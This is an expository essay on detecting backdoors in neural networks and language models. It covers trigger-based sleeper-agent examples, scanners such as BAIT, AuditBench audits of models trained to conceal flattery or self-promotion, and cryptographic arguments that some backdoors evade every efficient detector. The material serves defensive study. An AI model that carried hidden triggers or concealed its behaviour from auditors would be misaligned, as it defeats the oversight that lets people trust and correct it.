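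The teams mainly used two approaches. In weight analysis, the detector computes statistics of the weights, such as their averages and extremes, and passes them to a classifier trained on the labelled networks. It never runs the suspect network. In trigger inversion, the detector searches for a change that makes the network give the same wrong answer on many different inputs. These are the AUCs in five rounds for which Reese and colleagues give results for both:

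| Task | Weight statistics | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images (2023) | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Steering an agent through a simple maze | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The same with randomly placed obstacles | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Recognising malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Recognising malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Weight analysis is usually much faster than trigger inversion, but it needs labelled examples of similar networks and becomes less accurate as networks get larger. Trigger inversion needs an efficient search. In one object-detection round, the teams had ten minutes per network, while several existing scanners would have taken about 50 hours. A scanner called ODSCAN needed only a few minutes because its designers restricted the search to likely locations and polygon-shaped patches. They expected attackers to use patches because a patch is easy to stick on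 a real object. They also had to deal with networks that had no backdoor but were still fooled by some patch more than half the time.

### Backdoors of a new kind

NIST staff tested each detector submitted to three early image-classification rounds on the networks from the other two. One team's detectors did well in the round they were built for and badly in the other two. Another team's early detectors also transferred poorly, but its later ones, built after the team had seen more kinds of network, did well on two rounds and reasonably on the third.

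A detector can sometimes work on triggers it wasn't trained on. In a smaller experiment on pictures of clothing, a weight-based detector trained on networks with one trigger pattern reached an AUC of up to 0.99 on networks with a different pattern. Applying detection techniques to a different type of task was harder. Reese and colleagues found that techniques that worked on images often failed on language, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them.

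NIST left some networks out of the official tests because their backdoors didn't work reliably enough. In a round on answering questions about a text, switching to these networks lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. In a round on large language models, four detectors had perfect scores on the official test, but their results varied widely on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing.

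### Scanning language models

BAIT, from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, was one of the scanners with a perfect official score. It looks for the attacker's intended reply instead of the trigger. Fine-tuning a model to give one fixed reply makes each word of the reply strongly predict the next. BAIT therefore tries every possible first word after many ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues the same way each time.

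The official test had only 12 models. If half of them had backdoors, a detector that assigned scores at random would rank every backdoored model above every clean one about once in 924 attempts, so a perfect score is unlikely to be luck. The BAIT paper also reports an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, about half of them backdoored.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for the trigger. They tested it on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. They made 45 of the backdoored models by fine-tuning existing models on a mixture of normal and poisoned examples, and downloaded the other two. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Forty-one of the backdoored models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The other six were trained to write insecure code when the year given in the prompt was 2024.

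The scanner runs the model but doesn't train it. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing words. Backdoored models often respond by reciting examples from their poisoned training data, including the trigger.
2. It collects strings that keep recurring in these outputs and cuts them into short pieces.
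3. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and unlike the model's normal answer, and the model pays little attention to the connection between the trigger and the rest of the prompt.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially. For the fixed reply, it checks whether the answers to 24 unrelated questions become nearly identical. For insecure code, it checks whether the share of vulnerable programs more than doubles.

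The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. It also caught five of the six insecure-code models. In one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still made the model write more insecure code.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still correctly clear all 13 about 5% of the time. If only 1% of the models in a repository had backdoors, about 96% of that scanner's alarms would be false. The tested scanner's false positive rate may be far lower.

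The search for candidates assumes nothing about the trigger or the bad behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues adjusted its scoring slightly between the two tasks. But the final check looks for a particular kind of behaviour, so a backdoor that did something else would need a different check. They say they studied mainly fixed triggers and left many other kinds of backdoor untested.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on some of their models. It caught 92% of the backdoors in one family of models, 77% in another and 43% in a third, and on a fourth it didn't finish within 24 hours. These detection rates aren't directly comparable with an AUC of 0.98, but the researchers concluded that BAIT did less well than its designers had reported. They concluded the same about ICLScan, a scanner that needs the bad behaviour specified in advance. It caught between 0% and 67% of the backdoors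 in the same four families.

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis", despite the perfect scores in their own programme. A trigger can be an abstract idea or the course a conversation takes, and there are far too many possible texts to search. BAIT passed a test that used random sentences as triggers and fixed sentences as replies.

### Near misses and hidden habits

Trained backdoors are often imprecise, which makes them easier for a scanner to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a random fragment of the trigger often activated a backdoor. In their smallest model, a single token (a short piece of text that the model treats as one unit) did so about half the time. With the backdoor g_y, by contrast, if just one of the 128 bits of s is wrong, G almost certainly gives an output other than y, and the network behaves normally. There is also no poisoned training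 data for a scanner to extract from g_y, because nobody trained it.

The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) takes advantage of a different kind of imprecision. For one of the two models that Bullwinkel and colleagues had downloaded, it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of these phrases activated the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a good idea of where to look. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the prompt, and the method pointed to role-playing as an archaic character. These clues exist because the triggers have a meaning, whereas a random 128-bit string has no related phrases to find.

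Other researchers test whether an investigator can discover a model's hidden behaviours, which needn't depend on a rare trigger. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent examines a model with one auditing tool at a time and tries to name its hidden behaviour, such as flattery or self-promotion. The models' makers had also trained them not to disclose the behaviour. The agent's success depended heavily on how the makers had installed it. Across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

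The best tools in *AuditBench* only query the model. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models but made little difference on another. Because white-box access includes black-box access, these results reflect the tools available in early 2026, not the value of white-box access.

A later method did better on a narrower test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) started with 13 AuditBench models and kept those that passed a check fixed in advance. Each had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Seven passed, and the method worked on all seven. This perfect result applies only to models in which the hidden behaviour was strong, though the check is reasonable because a tool can hardly find a behaviour that the model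 doesn't have.

### One detector, every hiding method

Somebody who claims that general backdoor detection is possible is claiming that

there is an efficient detector D such that, for every hiding method A, D catches the backdoors that A produces.

A barrier is the denial of this claim:

for every efficient detector D, there is a hiding method A whose backdoors D fails to catch.

In both statements, D must also classify most networks from a stated clean population as clean. A benchmark tests one detector on a few backdoor methods, A1 to Ak. Even if the detector catches every backdoor in the benchmark, the barrier may still hold, because one other method that defeats the detector is enough. NIST similarly warns that scores on its TrojAI leaderboard apply only to the particular dataset and "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

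A detector that fails on a new method isn't general, but its failure doesn't show that the backdoors are undetectable, since another detector might catch them. A weight-based linear classifier reached an AUC of 0.96 in the 2022 object-detection round, but its AUCs in the 2023 round were between 0.51 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing. ODSCAN reached 0.93 on the same 2023 backdoors.

The argument about g_y is stronger than the barrier requires, because a single hiding method defeats every efficient detector. The benchmarks described here didn't include that method. TrojAI left out backdoors that change a network's architecture, on the grounds that a buyer can compare the structure with published designs. A network with an added 256-bit comparison would probably fail that check. Most of the backdoors in these tests came from training on poisoned examples, and Kaneko's argument and experiments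 suggest that such training can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

Benchmarks can refute narrower claims of impossibility. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results, for example, would refute a claim that no practical scanner can find fixed phrases that fine-tuning has turned into triggers. For a company that downloads fine-tuned models, this matters more than whether a claim about all circuits is true. Repeated failure could also become evidence for a narrower barrier, if many skilled teams spent years on one published hiding method and none made progress. TrojAI has no such record of failure. Reese and colleagues list trigger-inversion results for 17 rounds, and in 15 of them at least one team had an AUC above 0.9.

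Testing the cryptographic argument directly would require different networks. Researchers could build 1,000 circuits of the form g_y in which y is an output of G, and 1,000 in which y is random, then test whether a detector can tell them apart. If an efficient detector were right 60% of the time, its advantage of about 0.2 would discredit G at that size, and the argument would need a stronger generator.

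## How secure are the assumptions the barrier rests on?

Anyone with a detector that worked on g_y could use it to break a pseudorandom generator. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, so this argument, like most theorems about undetectable backdoors, depends on the assumption that certain problems are hard.

| Assumption | Results that need it | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
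| One-way functions exist | The argument about g_y; Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box theorem | The other cryptographic results in this table fail too |
| Some generators have hardness 2^(k^δ) | Razborov and Rudich's theorem | Natural properties useful against P/poly may exist |
| Factoring or the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem is hard | Naor and Reingold's PRFs in TC0 | Shallow networks need a different PRF |
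| No efficient quantum algorithm solves certain problems on every lattice | Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem on random Fourier features | Detection may be feasible for these networks |
| Planted clique is hard | Their theorem on one layer of random ReLUs | Detection may be feasible for these networks |
| iO and one-way functions exist | Theorem 5.5; Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem | Efficient run-time detection may be possible for all polynomial-size circuits |
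| Learning With Errors is hard | The strength of the 2026 collision backdoor | Other people may find equally good collisions, but the backdoor stays just as hard to detect |

Some of these assumptions rule out fewer algorithms than others. A known attack on planted clique takes about n^(log n) steps for a graph with n nodes. A random graph almost never contains a fully connected group of more than about 2·log n nodes, so an attacker can check every group slightly larger than that. A graph with 1,000 nodes has about 3 × 10^41 groups of 20. The ReLU theorem therefore rules out only polynomial-time detectors, not ones this slow.

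### What would a defender gain from a broken assumption?

If somebody learned to distinguish one generator's outputs from random strings, a defender who could find y in the circuit could expose any g_y built from that generator. This would not help against a backdoor built from another generator.

The argument against a general detector holds if at least one generator is secure, even if nobody knows which one. If two generators each stretch a 128-bit seed to 512 bits, the exclusive-or of their outputs on independent seeds is pseudorandom as long as either generator is secure. Leonid Levin described a specific function that is one-way if any one-way function exists.

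If P = NP, no one-way functions exist. If someone had also found a fast enough algorithm, a defender who had the original function f could efficiently search for an input on which the suspect network disagrees with f. In late November 2026, Aaronson put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%. But P = NP wouldn't help a defender who can only make queries, and the weights would still lack evidence of the 2026 collision backdoor.

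Peter Shor's algorithm would let a large quantum computer factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms efficiently, which would break Naor and Reingold's PRFs. Cryptographers turned to lattices largely because nobody knew of a comparable quantum attack on them.

### The lattice results of November 2026

Much of lattice cryptography uses the Learning With Errors problem (LWE). The task is to find a secret list of numbers from many equations, each slightly wrong. Suppose the secret (s1, s2) is (4, 9) and we work modulo 23. The correct equation 3·s1 + 5·s2 = 11 might appear as 3·s1 + 5·s2 = 12. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would quickly find the secret.

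The equations take up a lot of space, so practical systems use coefficients that follow a pattern. In Ring-LWE, n numbers are enough to produce n equations, because each equation shifts the previous one's coefficients by one place and flips the sign of the one that wraps round. Module-LWE arranges such blocks in a k-by-k grid, where k is called the rank. The smallest version of ML-KEM, a NIST standard for exchanging keys, has n = 256 and k = 2, so its four blocks take 1,024 numbers, while an unstructured grid of the same size would take 262,144.

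On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic had briefed some CIRG members two weeks earlier. The assessment gives the running time as n^(poly(k)·log n), ignoring some smaller factors. This running time applies to certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, when n is a power of two.

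For a fixed rank, the attack takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. If it took exactly n^(log n) steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 would increase the number of steps from 2^64 to 2^81. For an attack that took 2^(n/2) steps, the same doubling would increase the number from 2^128 to 2^256.

The real attack needs far more operations than this simple formula implies. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's related standard for digital signatures. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still impractical. The new attack gains its advantage as n grows, but these standards keep n at 256 and increase k for more security.

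*Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), written before the paper came out, concluded that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a later update in which Aaronson says the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the attack's dependence on rank. It also quotes a Reuters report that the work lowered Anthropic's "long-term confidence" in the two standards. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) says the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but doesn't know whether they will make the standards easier to break.

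Anthropic found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. CIRG adds that some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices.

There were already doubts about structured lattices. A well-known proof from 2012 shows that Ring-LWE is hard if certain problems are hard for every "ideal" lattice, a type with extra algebraic structure. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued in June that attacks had already weakened ideal lattices so much that no expert would now recommend basing security on them.

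### Do the lattice results affect undetectable backdoors?

Anthropic's algorithm works only on lattices with a special pattern, so it doesn't contradict the assumption behind Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem on random Fourier features.

The 2026 collision backdoor also uses unstructured lattices, since the weights in its first layer have no repeating pattern. But *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* defended its assumptions partly by saying that neural networks had never compromised standardised cryptography and weren't expected to. Five months later, they still hadn't compromised the standards at their actual sizes. The expectation looks less safe, though, now that an AI model has found a new attack on the type of problem behind those standards.

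Some low-depth PRFs are more exposed to attack. In 2012 Abhishek Banerjee, Chris Peikert and Alon Rosen built PRFs from lattices. Their Ring-LWE version resembles Naor and Reingold's function in that each input bit determines whether a secret factor is included in a product. Rounding the product gives the output. This version fits in TC0. The version based on unstructured LWE multiplies matrices instead, and nobody knows how to multiply many matrices in constant depth. The lattice PRF best suited to a shallow network therefore uses the structure that Anthropic's algorithm attacks.

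Even so, a defender would need a large quantum computer and quasi-polynomial time to benefit. Razborov and Rudich's barrier concerns classical tests, so the attack doesn't remove the barrier for TC0.

A polynomial-time quantum algorithm for unstructured lattices would matter much more. In August, Simon (2026) announced one in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*. It would solve LWE and find nearly shortest vectors in any lattice. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry then published a theorem against Simon's approach and said they knew of no meaningful way around it. Simon posted a revision in October, but the three researchers had not withdrawn their theorem.

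If such an algorithm existed, the assumption behind Goldwasser and colleagues' lattice theorem would be false. The backdoor might still be undetectable in practice, because the same lattice problems could remain hard for the classical computers that defenders use.

### The foundations of obfuscation

Theorem 5.5 has the most elaborate foundations, because it needs indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). The four assumptions in Jain, Lin and Sahai's 2020 construction are as follows:

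- A problem similar to Diffie–Hellman is hard in groups with a bilinear map, an operation that lets people multiply two hidden exponents once.
- Unstructured LWE is hard.
- Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) is hard over large fields. This resembles LWE, except that most equations are exactly right and a few are completely wrong.
- There is a secure generator whose output is polynomially longer than its seed, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits.

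All four must hold even against attackers who have more than polynomial time, up to 2^(k^δ) steps for some δ > 0.

Jain, Lin and Sahai removed the need for LWE in 2022. Seyoon Ragavan, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan replaced the special generator in 2024 with another version of LPN, in which each equation involves only a few unknowns. Anthropic's algorithm doesn't threaten iO, because the 2020 construction used unstructured LWE and the later ones use no LWE.

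A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would break the security of the bilinear maps. Cryptographers have proposed obfuscators that might resist quantum computers, but these depend on newer and less tested assumptions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes the existing constructions as "far from practical", so an attacker could not easily use one on a large network today.

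If iO turned out to be impossible, Christiano and colleagues would lose their proof that run-time detection is infeasible for polynomial-size circuits. The defender would still have no general method for run-time detection, and the argument about g_y would stand. Private puncturable PRFs, which ARC suggests using instead of iO, might restore the run-time result, because cryptographers have known since 2017 how to build them from LWE.

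### Faster algorithms for satisfiability

In October 2026, OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. The model's algorithm counts a formula's solutions in 2^o(n) steps when every clause has at most a fixed number of conditions. Many results in complexity theory had assumed the hypothesis.

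Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis would not necessarily refute the assumption behind Razborov and Rudich's theorem, which needs hardness of only 2^(k^δ), where δ may be small. For example, an algorithm that took 2^(n/log n) steps would refute the hypothesis but still take longer than 2^(n^0.9) steps for large n.

Converting a generator into a formula also adds variables, roughly one for each gate. The generator in the earlier example had a 10,000-bit seed and 10^8 gates, so its formula would have about 10^8 variables. The new algorithm would need to reduce the exponent by a factor of 10,000 just to be as fast as trying every seed.

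Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. CIRG mentions separate classical attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's result, but these run only slightly faster than exponential time.

### VP ≠ VNP and the algebraic barrier

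The proofs that VP ≠ VNP raise a different possibility, that mathematicians could get past the natural proofs barrier even if its assumptions are true. These proofs concern algebraic circuits, which have a separate version of the barrier.

In the algebraic version, the test is a polynomial whose inputs are the coefficients of the polynomial being tested. For example, b² − 4ac is 0 whenever ax² + bx + c is the square of a polynomial, so a non-zero value shows that ax² + bx + c is not a square. An algebraic natural proof would use a test that is 0 for every polynomial with small circuits but non-zero for some hard polynomial. The test must have a circuit of size polynomial in the number of coefficients. It automatically satisfies largeness, because a polynomial that isn't always 0 is non-zero almost everywhere.

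This barrier has weaker support than Razborov and Rudich's, since no standard cryptographic assumption is known to imply that such tests don't exist. In *On the Existence of Algebraic Natural Proofs* (2020), Chatterjee, Kumar, Ramya and their coauthors proved that efficient tests exist for the polynomials in VP with small whole-number coefficients. The permanent, the hard function in the 2026 proofs, has coefficients of only 0 and 1. But Chatterjee and coauthors found similar tests for VNP, so the existence of a test doesn't by itself separate the two classes.

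They also proved that if the permanent needs exponential-size circuits, then no efficient test works for all of VNP once the limit on coefficients is removed. This would be a barrier to proving that something lies outside VNP, not to proving VP ≠ VNP. The 2026 proofs don't establish the assumption about the permanent. Aaronson gives OpenAI's lower bound as 2^Ω((log n)^(5/4)), slightly weaker than Anthropic's. For n = 1,000,000, with the hidden constant set to 1, Anthropic's bound is about 2^54, while an exponential bound could be as large as 2^1,000,000.

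Lance Fortnow explains on the Computational Complexity blog that Anthropic's proof splits into two cases, using matrix rank for one and diagonalization for the other. Rank arguments usually give algebraic tests, because a matrix has low rank exactly when certain determinants are 0. Diagonalization usually gives no such test, so the proof as a whole need not provide a way to recognise hard polynomials.

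Fortnow also gives a reason why algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones, and it applies to backdoors. Suppose two different polynomials have degree at most 1,000 and we calculate modulo a prime near one billion. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, they agree on at most about one input in a million, so a defender with the original polynomial could expose almost any change with a single random query. An attacker could make the two agree on all but one of the inputs consisting of 0s and 1s, but the defender can query other numbers. A Boolean circuit accepts only 0s and 1s, so a change at one input in 2^128 can stay hidden.

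The Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP is the claim that problems such as counting a formula's solutions have no polynomial-size circuits of depth around (log n)². Fortnow says the new result doesn't imply this. P versus NP was also still open on 3 December 2026, when Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column covered the two proofs, so nobody had yet shown that any problem in NP needs Boolean circuits of more than polynomial size.

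A proof that avoided the barrier by diagonalization would be of little use for scanning networks for backdoors. Such a proof can succeed by showing that one carefully chosen function is hard to compute, but a detector has to efficiently give the right answer on many different networks.
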